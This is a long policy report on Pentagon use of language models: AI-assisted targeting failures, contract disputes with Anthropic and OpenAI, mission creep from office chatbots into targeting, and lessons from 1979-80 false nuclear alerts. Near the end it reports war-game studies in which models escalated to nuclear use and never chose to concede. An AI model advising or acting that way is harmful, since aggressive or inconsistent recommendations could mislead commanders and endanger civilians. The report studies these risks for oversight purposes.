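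Targeting experts have proposed software that would compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person, according to The Decoder, in a proposal first reported by the Los Angeles Times. The software would very likely have flagged the school, but it would also raise false alarms, because public maps contain mistakes and a military site can stand beside a shop. If it flagged 50 of 1,000 targets and each took an analyst two hours to resolve, 13 analysts could resolve them all in one eight-hour shift.

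Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that a similar feature was feasible before the war. Nobody has published how many bad targets it misses. The feature would not find a note in a system that Maven can't read, so the department would also need to connect its databases.

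AI could make targeting safer by comparing every target with recent imagery and public maps, when a tired analyst might check only a few. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can produce the same errors faster. He recommends assessing the effects of AI-assisted operations afterwards, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the tools help. At Minab, this would require the department to finish the intelligence review and pass the findings to the people who maintain Maven.

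None of these measures would have guaranteed a different result. A commander under pressure to deliver an overwhelming first strike could have dismissed a warning or waived the exercise, though investigators might then have had a record of that decision.

### Anthropic's two limits

While the department was relying on Claude, it was in a dispute with Anthropic over what the model could be used for. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being able to use the software for "all lawful purposes". After talks broke down, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides went to court.

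Anthropic's two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, did not cover target recommendation. If Claude ranked a list of buildings and an officer approved the strikes, the weapon was not fully autonomous. Searching for military sites in Iran was also not surveillance of Americans. Even if Anthropic had won every point in the negotiation, Central Command could still have used Claude in the same way on the first day of the war.

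The company's limit on weapons use therefore depends, like the decision-support label, on a person giving approval. Requiring approval is a reasonable limit on autonomy, because removing the person removes whatever protection the review provides, but it is a poor substitute for a limit on error. A contract could have allowed target recommendation only after tests on representative files, or required the department to measure how many planted mistakes its reviewers approved.

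The department had a fair objection to letting a company decide which lawful military operations its software may support. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and a supplier that withdraws during a war could put troops at risk. But this objection is about who should choose the uses, and it doesn't explain why a permitted use should go ahead without evidence that the model is good enough for it. Under Chauncey Starr's division of labor, the government would set the acceptable failure rate and Anthropic would help measure the actual one. Neither "all lawful purposes" nor the company's two limits required anyone to do that.

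### The models that replaced Claude

On May 1, the department increased the number of AI companies cleared to supply frontier models for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry report that it did not add evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to match.

On September 10, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of the classified work that used Anthropic's models had moved to other companies and that the rest was due to move by the end of the month. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago", so Claude's part in the system had ended well before September.

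Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model, and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. Speed can matter in a war, but neither speed nor user preference shows which model produces the fewest invented facts about a target or most often detects conflicts between reports. An officer may well prefer a model because its fluent answers seem to need the least checking.

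Michael also called the Pentagon's dependence on a single model a mistake, since any company can fall behind its competitors. Using several reduces that risk, and a headquarters could have a second model check the first one's nominations for errors. That check would help most with mistakes that only one of them makes. If both received the Minab record, both could describe the school as a military facility, and the officer might take their agreement as confirmation.

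Each replacement also makes earlier evidence less useful. Officers who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would have to learn this again for ChatGPT or Grok, and the department would have to repeat any tests of human review on the same practice files, including the one for the former barracks that is now a clinic.

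## How Pentagon chatbots moved from office work to operations

The Department of Defense had spent three years bringing commercial language models onto its networks by the time it replaced Claude in Maven. In 2023 a senior Navy official advised against using the models in operations, but by 2026 the military was using them to help choose targets.

Mission creep is the spread of a system from its approved use to more dangerous uses without a new assessment. Department leaders announced most of this expansion in advance, so they can fairly deny that it was accidental, but an announced plan can still include uses for which nobody has tested the model.

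### Three years of approvals

In August 2023 the deputy secretary of defense created Task Force Lima within the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to guide the Department of Defense's work on generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. The department's *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force* (2023), the founding memo, gave the group the potentially conflicting jobs of speeding up promising projects and identifying their risks.

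That September the Navy's acting chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, wrote that commercial models such as ChatGPT were "not recommended for operational use cases". Federal News Network reported that the advice applied until officials had investigated and approved security controls. Rathbun worried that sailors could leak secrets by typing them into the models, which save every prompt. A secure network solves that problem, but it doesn't make a model's answers more accurate. She relied on thorough human review for accuracy.

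Thirteen months later, the Marine Corps announced authorized language models for its unclassified and secret networks in *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (2024). In January 2026, its *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* still listed the Navy guidance of September 6, 2023, as a reference. The Navy's advice was compatible with the spread of the models because the advice depended on security approval.

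Task Force Lima finished in December 2024. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) lists invented facts and limited testing methods among the technology's problems. The task force wanted users to understand the models' limits before deploying them in "safety or security critical applications", and it recommended placing test teams inside pilot projects. The summary gives no acceptable error rate for any use. After the task force finished, the CDAO closed it and divided its work among several offices.

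The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell took over the pilots that month. DefenseScoop reported that the task force had sorted possible uses into 15 areas. CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* web page lists human resources and procurement under "enterprise management", and lists decision support and intelligence under "warfighting". So operational use was part of the plan by 2024 at the latest.

In July 2025 the CDAO announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). It was also offering generative models inside existing platforms, including Maven and the department's main business data platform, Advana. Both budget and targeting staff could now use such models in their usual software.

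GenAI.mil followed on December 9. The website gives the department's staff access to commercial chatbots for unclassified work, starting with Google's Gemini. Emil Michael said 3 million employees, troops and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of that week, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). Michael expected them to find new uses and then take the models to "the higher classification levels".

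In May 2026, the Defense Department, which has also called itself the War Department since September 2025, announced agreements with eight companies to use AI on its classified networks. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for networks that handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for a level above it. Some of the companies were still finalizing their contracts, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The department said the models would "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments". As evidence of progress, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* cited the use of GenAI.mil, where 1.3 million people had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which are custom assistants that carry out tasks, in five months.

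Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil on August 31. ChatGPT was meant for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. Claude was not added because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, although a federal judge had ruled days earlier that the Pentagon's action against the company was illegal. By late September, the site had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

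### How a harmless summary becomes dangerous

A model can move from office work to targeting without being modified. The move changes the data it can read, the people who use it and the people who receive its output.

Suppose a personnel office uses a language model to summarize service records for a promotion board, on an approved system other than GenAI.mil, which bars personal data. The model leaves out something important in 2 percent of its summaries. If it omits a training course, an officer might miss a promotion, but the officer can read the summary and complain, so the office reasonably accepts the risk.

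An intelligence section then gets the same model on the secret network and uses it to summarize reports about a town. Analysts can correct the summaries as long as they keep opening the original reports, but the people described in the reports can't. A few months later, an administrator lets targeting staff search the folder of summaries, and a planner copies one about a house into a target file. The summary leaves out the original report's mention that a family had moved in.

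| Where the summary goes | What changed | What the approving office checked | Worst result of an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion board | Nothing yet | Whether the system may hold personal data | An officer misses a promotion |
| Intelligence section | Data and users | Whether the model may run on a secret network | An analyst misjudges the town |
| Target file | Recipients | Whether targeting staff may open the folder | A strike kills a family |

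Each office reasonably checked secrecy or access, but none asked how often the summaries leave out civilians, because none was approving a targeting tool. The planner didn't buy or install anything, so no purchase prompted a safety review either.

The risk also grows as staff combine summaries. If a target file draws on 20 summaries and each has an independent 2 percent chance of missing something important, the chance that at least one does is about 33 percent. The personnel office's test result would still be accurate, but a commander who relied on it would badly underestimate the chance that the file is missing something important.

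Summarizing is partly a general skill, so good results in one office are a reason to try the model in another. But what belongs in a summary depends on its purpose. An analyst studying a militia's finances may not need to know who lives in a house, so a good summary for that analyst can leave the family out. The same summary is dangerously incomplete in a target file. A test on the analyst's task would not reveal the problem, because leaving the family out is correct there.

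This route is hypothetical, and no public evidence shows that a summary written for another purpose has led to a US strike. But the department has made new connections easy to build. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a set of government slides, explains how staff can create an agent with plain-English instructions and connect it to live data from the War Data Platform, formerly Advana. Olness, who manages a data exchange program for the department's standards office, also wants to bring the approach to the secret network.

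An agent can read only the data that its user has permission to see. This is a good security rule, but it doesn't control what anyone does with the answer. Olness tells users to check the AI's claims against the original documents and data. Someone who receives the answer later may not have permission to open those sources, and so couldn't check the claims.

### Maven beyond targeting

Maven has spread in the opposite direction, from targeting into office work. A Pentagon official said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened access to Maven on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

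Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used to analyze data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Its newer uses include logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Stanley wants to link data on these areas across the department, partly because the war with Iran showed that leaders needed a better view of their munitions stocks.

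This could make operations safer, because a planner who can see that a unit has run out of precise weapons won't plan a strike that depends on them. In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a formal program of record by the end of the fiscal year. That status usually brings a steadier budget, which could help pay for continuing safety work.

Using office records for targeting is dangerous because the people who keep them don't know how targeting staff will use them. A supply clerk might record a fuel point's position to the nearest kilometer because the truck drivers know the way. That is far too coarse if planners later rely on the entry to keep artillery fire away from friendly troops. The clerk did the original job properly, and the software displayed the record correctly.

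Replacing several systems with one also removes a way to find mistakes. Conflicting entries for a building in two old databases might have prompted someone to check. If Maven's administrators merge the databases and keep the wrong entry, every user will see that entry with no sign of the conflict.

The growth in users also matters for human review. A test in January of how well Maven's users caught errors would have covered at most half the number who now have access. Some of the new users will only order spare parts, so a program would need to identify those who handle targets and repeat the test with them.

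### What the contracts say about uses and testing

*The Intercept* sued for records of the 2025 contracts and their later amendments, and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). That wording covers both a supply forecast and a target list, so it can't serve as a safety approval for any particular use. Amendments added products and services, but the government redacted the descriptions of them.

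OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". Choosing whom to bomb is a high-stakes decision, but it might not count as automated if an officer approves the model's list. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons might not apply in that case either.

The clearest reference to testing is a task called "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that one version of the contract defined these as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the department say that this version was a draft and that the final contract omits the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. Even if the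 final contract included the phrase, it would concern refusals, not accuracy.

In OpenAI's February 27 amendment, which covers classified networks, the government left the headings of the testing task and a section called "System Oversight" but redacted all the text below them. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet produced their agreements for classified networks, which may include one.

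Other contract terms could support proper testing. The department may give the companies benchmark datasets built around its own uses, which a test of target-file summaries would require. OpenAI may also place engineers with military commands, where they could notice staff starting to use a summary tool for something new, but the contracts don't show that anyone has assigned them to watch for this.

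The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest and wants independent assessors instead. Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, so excluding them would waste useful evidence. But a company that hopes to sell its next model has a reason to play down the faults of its current one, so the department needs its own staff to check the forecasts.

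### Speed as policy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the AI Acceleration Strategy on January 9, 2026, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He made fielding new models within 30 days a primary criterion for buying them. The memo requires officials to eliminate "blockers," including testing, certification and network authorizations, where these slow experiments and fielding. The Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any that no statute requires.

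Hegseth's main reason is competition. The memo describes military AI as a race and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Models are improving quickly, so a year-old model may be much worse than its successor. Hegseth also wants to learn from use by giving operators tools, collecting their feedback within days and sending out updates. In a speech covered in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats barriers to AI development as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

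Critics sometimes understate the case for speed. If a new model produces half as many invented facts as the old one, a six-month approval process leaves staff with twice as many of them as necessary for six months. Task Force Lima had already complained that procurement rules designed for hardware hindered the continuous testing that generative AI needs. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the strategy but agree that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago.

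But this argument works only if someone knows the new model is better at the task. Hegseth's memo requires measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, along with benchmarks for "model objectivity", but it doesn't require error rates for particular uses. It also bases future funding mainly on usage and mission impact, so an office that finds a second use for its summary tool strengthens its case for funding. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. An official who wanted to avoid mission creep would be working against these incentives.

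Critics also doubt that the department can do the testing it still needs. *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026) argues that the board turns oversight into a negotiable exception, and that contracts for "any lawful use" shift risk management to the government. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the department had cut its operational test office in half, and that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the four contracts had allowed. Kane and Chaudhry add that rushed evaluation can be self-defeating, because troops stop using tools whose failures surprise them. They also report that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

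In a letter that month, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth how the department compares models' accuracy for a particular use and validates AI-generated targeting information. Warren objected that the department had cited only how much the tools were used as evidence of success. Heavy use shows that staff find the tools helpful, but it isn't evidence of accuracy.

The department still does some checks. It put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil only after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Security testers look for ways that data could leak or an intruder could get in, so they could approve a system that summarizes target reports badly. Rathbun's 2023 condition would also have allowed such a system.

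### Ways to stop mission creep

The department could approve each model for a named use, such as "condensing English-language service records for staff who have the originals". Using it for target files would then require a new approval. Reviewing 200,000 agents for an hour each would take about 100 staff-years, so the department couldn't examine every one in depth. A five-minute check of whether each agent's output could influence the use of force would take about eight staff-years, and reviewers could spend longer on the few agents whose output could.

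The Navy ordered its commands to report all their current and planned generative AI tools within 15 days, Executive Gov reported. But a list of tools doesn't show how each one is used, and one chatbot can have thousands of uses. Even if commands listed uses, staff could describe one so broadly, as "summarizing documents" for example, that almost any task would fit.

A second rule would require a reassessment whenever a model's output reaches a new recipient. This rule addresses the summary example most directly, because the danger increased when targeting staff gained access to the folder. MIL-STD-882E already has similar provisions. Engineers should re-evaluate software control categories when older functions become part of a larger group of connected systems, and program offices must consider changes in interfaces and users after fielding.

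The work required would depend on the number of connections. If each test took 150 staff hours, the same as an audit of 300 target records, testing 50 connections into targeting systems would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four staff-years. A program whose contract ceiling exceeds $1 billion could afford that. Someone would also have to map where the outputs go.

This rule would miss a planner who retypes a summary or reads it aloud in a briefing. It would also miss the change if analysts gradually stopped opening the original reports, so that the summary went from a reading aid to their only source while the model, data and recipients stayed the same. Periodically testing analysts with summaries that deliberately leave out information could detect this.

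A blunter remedy would be to keep office chatbots off any network that carries targeting data, or to block them from writing to the target database. Blocking writes is cheaper and more precise, but staff would have to enter useful information into the database by hand. Complete separation would require duplicate computers, and officials already call the shortage of secure computing one of their biggest challenges. It could also lead to deaths by cutting planners off from warnings like the analyst's notes about the Minab school.

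Existing networks separate information by secrecy, which is a poor guide to danger. A holiday schedule and a target file can both be on the secret network, and the companies cleared in May can supply models there. The separation also depends on correct labels. Olness warns that AI can combine unclassified records into a picture that should be classified. In October the department began a pilot that uses AI to manage classification itself, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). A document mislabeled by that software could end up on the wrong network.

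Usage logs would let investigators trace a sentence in a target file back to the prompt that produced it. A program could also use them to notice that people in a targeting cell had started using an office tool. The logs would need secure storage because a record of every prompt would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service, which was Rathbun's original worry. Reviewing them would also take time. Checking one in 1,000 of the 30 million prompts, at a minute each, would take 500 hours.

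Logs mostly reveal a problem after it has started, and they can't show whether a commander relied on a summary or ignored it. They help only if someone has the job of reading them, and outsiders would learn nothing unless the department published the results. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November, and that experts urged the renamed office to share more with the public, as the CDAO had done.

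The most worthwhile steps are probably reassessing the connections that feed targeting and using logs to find undeclared ones. The software could also label each summary with its approved use, and the target database could reject text with the wrong label. Someone could bypass the label by retyping the text, but labeling would still prevent people from mistakenly copying a file without knowing where it came from.

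The Barrier Removal Board could waive any of these measures if they existed only as department policy. Congress could protect the reassessment rule by putting it into law, though a badly written law would be slow to fix and might delay a tool that troops urgently needed. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by applying the rule only to outputs that inform decisions to use force and letting a named official grant short written exceptions in emergencies.

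## Advice in nuclear warning and command

The US missile warning system was used for decision support long before language models existed. It collects evidence of an attack and shows it to officers and, if they take it seriously, to the president, but it cannot launch weapons. In 1979 and 1980 it gave several false warnings of a Soviet attack, and the official reviews are an unusually good record of what happens when advisory equipment goes wrong.

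### From a sensor to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), described the US missile warning chain as it worked then. Satellites detected the heat of a burning missile motor, and computers compared it with heat signatures from earlier Soviet launches. Minutes later, ground radars would pick up the missile. Heat and radar echoes are different kinds of physical evidence, so a fault in one type of sensor was unlikely to produce both.

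NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, analyzed the data in Colorado. It sent the results to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, and to the Pentagon's command center and its backup. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data straight to all four command posts.

Officers then judged the evidence in conferences. Duty officers held a missile display conference, and if NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff joined a threat assessment conference. The president would join at the third level, a missile attack conference, which nobody had convened. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and 147 more about possible threats to North America. Four events in 1979 and 1980 led to threat assessment conferences,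 and none was an attack.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine can take much less. Suppose NORAD needs eight minutes to assess a warning, aides need five to reach and brief the president, and the military needs five to send out an order. The president would then have 12 of the 30 minutes to decide. A submarine missile with a 15-minute flight would land before the military finished sending the order, even if the president decided instantly.

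The equipment has changed since 1980. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current US warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the sensor data.

### A training tape on live screens

On November 9, 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. NORAD took eight minutes to reach a conclusion about them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had mistakenly put a training tape of a simulated large Soviet attack into a NORAD computer, and the system sent the simulation across the US nuclear command network.

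Officers called a threat assessment conference, the stage at which commanders start protecting their forces. Some were skeptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. Warning center staff also contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles.

The officers needed a source independent of the NORAD computer. Studying the screen more closely would have helped very little, because the tape was designed to resemble an attack.

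*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traced the error to testing on the live system. In response, NORAD set up a separate $16 million test facility where developers could try out software without connecting to the real warning computers.

### A faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

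The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Soon the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles as well. A military briefing in the National Security Archive's collection lists missile counts that appeared suddenly, such as 200 and 2,000.

Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false. The direct feeds from the satellites and radars showed nothing. The supposed attack followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

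Aircraft kept moving in response to the alarm even after officers had stopped believing it. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered other preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way. Another airborne command post, near Washington, taxied into position for an emergency takeoff, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

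Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in a multiplexer, a device that packaged NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

The first attempt to fix the problem did not work properly. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, described three incidents in two weeks, starting with a six-second one on May 28. After the June 3 incident, NORAD changed its software to recognize the error. On June 6 it ran the same equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. The new software did not immediately identify them as false, and bomber crews started their engines again. A White House memo from that day,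 *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), called the information almost identical to that of June 3.

NORAD then made more thorough changes. It added programs that checked each message from input to transmission, and a screen that let its staff see for the first time what the other command posts were receiving. It also removed missile counts from the test messages. SAC had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Under the new instructions, the officer would in most conditions first compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data.

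### Why officials repaired equipment that only advised

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war. In their view, the system as a whole worked because people recognized that the information was bad and prevented any irrevocable step. This is probably the best historical evidence for the argument that a person who makes the decision will catch the machine's errors.

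Many users of military AI, such as an officer with 72 seconds and a model's summary, lack the advantages these officers had. These officers had direct feeds from two types of sensor and could telephone colleagues who saw different screens. They also dealt with possible threats about twice a week, so they knew what a harmless one looked like.

Crews started bombers and an aircraft took off on unconfirmed information before anyone rejected the false warnings. The senators considered the bomber alert prudent, since aircraft that stay on the ground may not survive a real attack. But Soviet commanders who noticed the alert might have seen preparations for an American strike. GAO was less reassuring than the senators, writing that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and Brown told Carter he considered the situation "very serious".

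The multiplexer didn't assess threats or recommend anything, so an engineer who checked only the parts of the system that make decisions would have ignored it. Asking what happens if a part produces a wrong number would have revealed that the multiplexer could send bomber crews running to their aircraft. Because SAC's old instruction was to act at once on whatever the display showed, the displayed information closely matched the kind that MIL-STD-882E puts in its second most demanding control category.

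A false warning can also cause staff to miss a real one. Hart and Goldwater noted confusion at the command posts after staff had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Even if human review had stopped every false alarm, it could still have failed in such an attack.

The reviewers disagreed about the rules for buying warning computers. Hart and Goldwater complained that officials followed the same procedures they used to buy computers for payroll and record-keeping, and wanted warning computers exempted. GAO found no evidence that the purchasing rules had caused the false alarms, but it blamed years of delay partly on an order to use standard military computers. These had so little capacity that NORAD had to postpone 49 warning requirements.

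GAO's finding is more useful for language models because a department can also buy one standard model for every use. Progress after 1980 was slow. GAO (1985) testified that the warning system still used incompatible computers and that its main command center still had no uninterruptible power supply.

### What officials want AI to do

US Strategic Command, which is now responsible for nuclear forces, supports using AI. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that advanced AI would "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* reports that Cotton also wanted a human decision in the loop, and that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has continued the emphasis on technology. At the command's 2026 symposium, Correll listed integrating AI and autonomous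 systems alongside modernizing nuclear command, control and communications, according to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

These remarks are about AI in general, so they don't settle what a language model may do. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has been more specific. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported in September that the office wants AI to make sense of confusing missile-defense data. A Ukrainian news summary, InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), adds that the product should combine radar, satellite images, live video and intelligence reports, including secret ones. The product should also give operators alerts with confidence levels within five seconds of new data arriving, and connect to automated command systems.

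The project covers air and missile defense generally, and the office has not described it as part of the nuclear launch process. But anyone who used such a product to judge whether a nuclear attack had begun would be relying on its advice. The intelligence reports are text, so a language model could plausibly process them.

Outside government, Peters (2026) argues in *AI in the nuclear fight?* that AI could help people "understand escalation pathways", but that responsible states can't let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The table separates four uses that a phrase such as "AI in nuclear command" can cover.

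| Use | Example | What a wrong answer could do | Time to find the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Drafting options for a possible crisis | Leave a restrained option off the list that a president later sees | Months or years |
| Intelligence analysis | Summarizing reports of submarine movements | Make an exercise look like preparation for war | Hours or days |
| Warning | Combining satellite and radar data into an alert | Report an attack that isn't happening, or miss one that is | Minutes |
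| Launch authority | Ordering the use of a weapon | Start a nuclear war | None |

Officials who promise human control usually rule out only the use in the last row, which is the most dangerous one. But a mistake made in planning can last until a crisis, when a president with 12 minutes to decide will probably choose from options that staff wrote long before.

### Promises that a human will decide

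In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress adopted a narrower policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

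The accounts of the November 2026 talks between Presidents Trump and Xi are less definite. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither account defines involvement or control.

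*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

These commitments to keep a human in charge are worth having because a state could gain by giving up control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat may be more believable if the leader can no longer back down. A state that promises to keep a human in charge gives up that advantage and removes the risk that a software fault launches a weapon by itself.

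But the promises set no standard for how good the advice must be. A warning system that reports a false attack every week complies as fully as one that does so once a century, as long as a president decides whether to retaliate. The 2022 policy comes closest to covering advice, since it mentions "informing" the president. It still requires only that a person take part, and an officer who reads out a model's false summary would meet that requirement.

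Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these tools narrow the choices before a person considers them, even though that person formally authorizes the use of force. They also note that, under the authorization act for fiscal year 2026, a Pentagon team is to develop a standardized framework for assessing AI models. That framework could supply the missing standard if it sets error limits for warning and nuclear planning, not just for models in general.

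In November, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) called for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. States could base some of these safeguards on the 1980 repairs, promising that no alert will reach a leader unless two kinds of sensor support it, that officers can always see the sensor data without AI processing, and that nobody will test software on live warning computers. Rivals would find these promises hard to verify because they can't inspect each other's warning software. A state would still benefit from keeping them, since a false alarm in its own system endangers its own population.

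### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play or advise national leaders. Jensen and colleagues describe an early study by Rivera and others (2024) in which most models escalated in war games between invented countries and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and others found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis with no nuclear options.

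In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each of 329 turns, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76 percent. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

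Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but the simulation's accident rule, which sometimes replaced a choice with a more escalatory one, changed it to all-out war. The set-up was also intentionally artificial. Payne invented the countries, gave one a risk-tolerant leader, let models win or lose, and in some instructions told a model that its opportunity might not come again.

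Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test and collected many more responses. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation, and varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these recommended threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 percent of each model's responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

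Part of the apparent contradiction between the results comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and two models each made a choice every turn, so a typical game had about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include nuclear use. That is half of Payne's figure. The rest could come from the competitive set-up, the opponent's moves or the different models.

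For decision support, the most worrying result is how often a model's answer changed when the same prompt was run again. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42 percent. A staff officer who asks once sees one confident answer, with no sign that asking again might produce a nuclear threat. Software could easily reveal this inconsistency by running each question several times and showing all the answers. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, because Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

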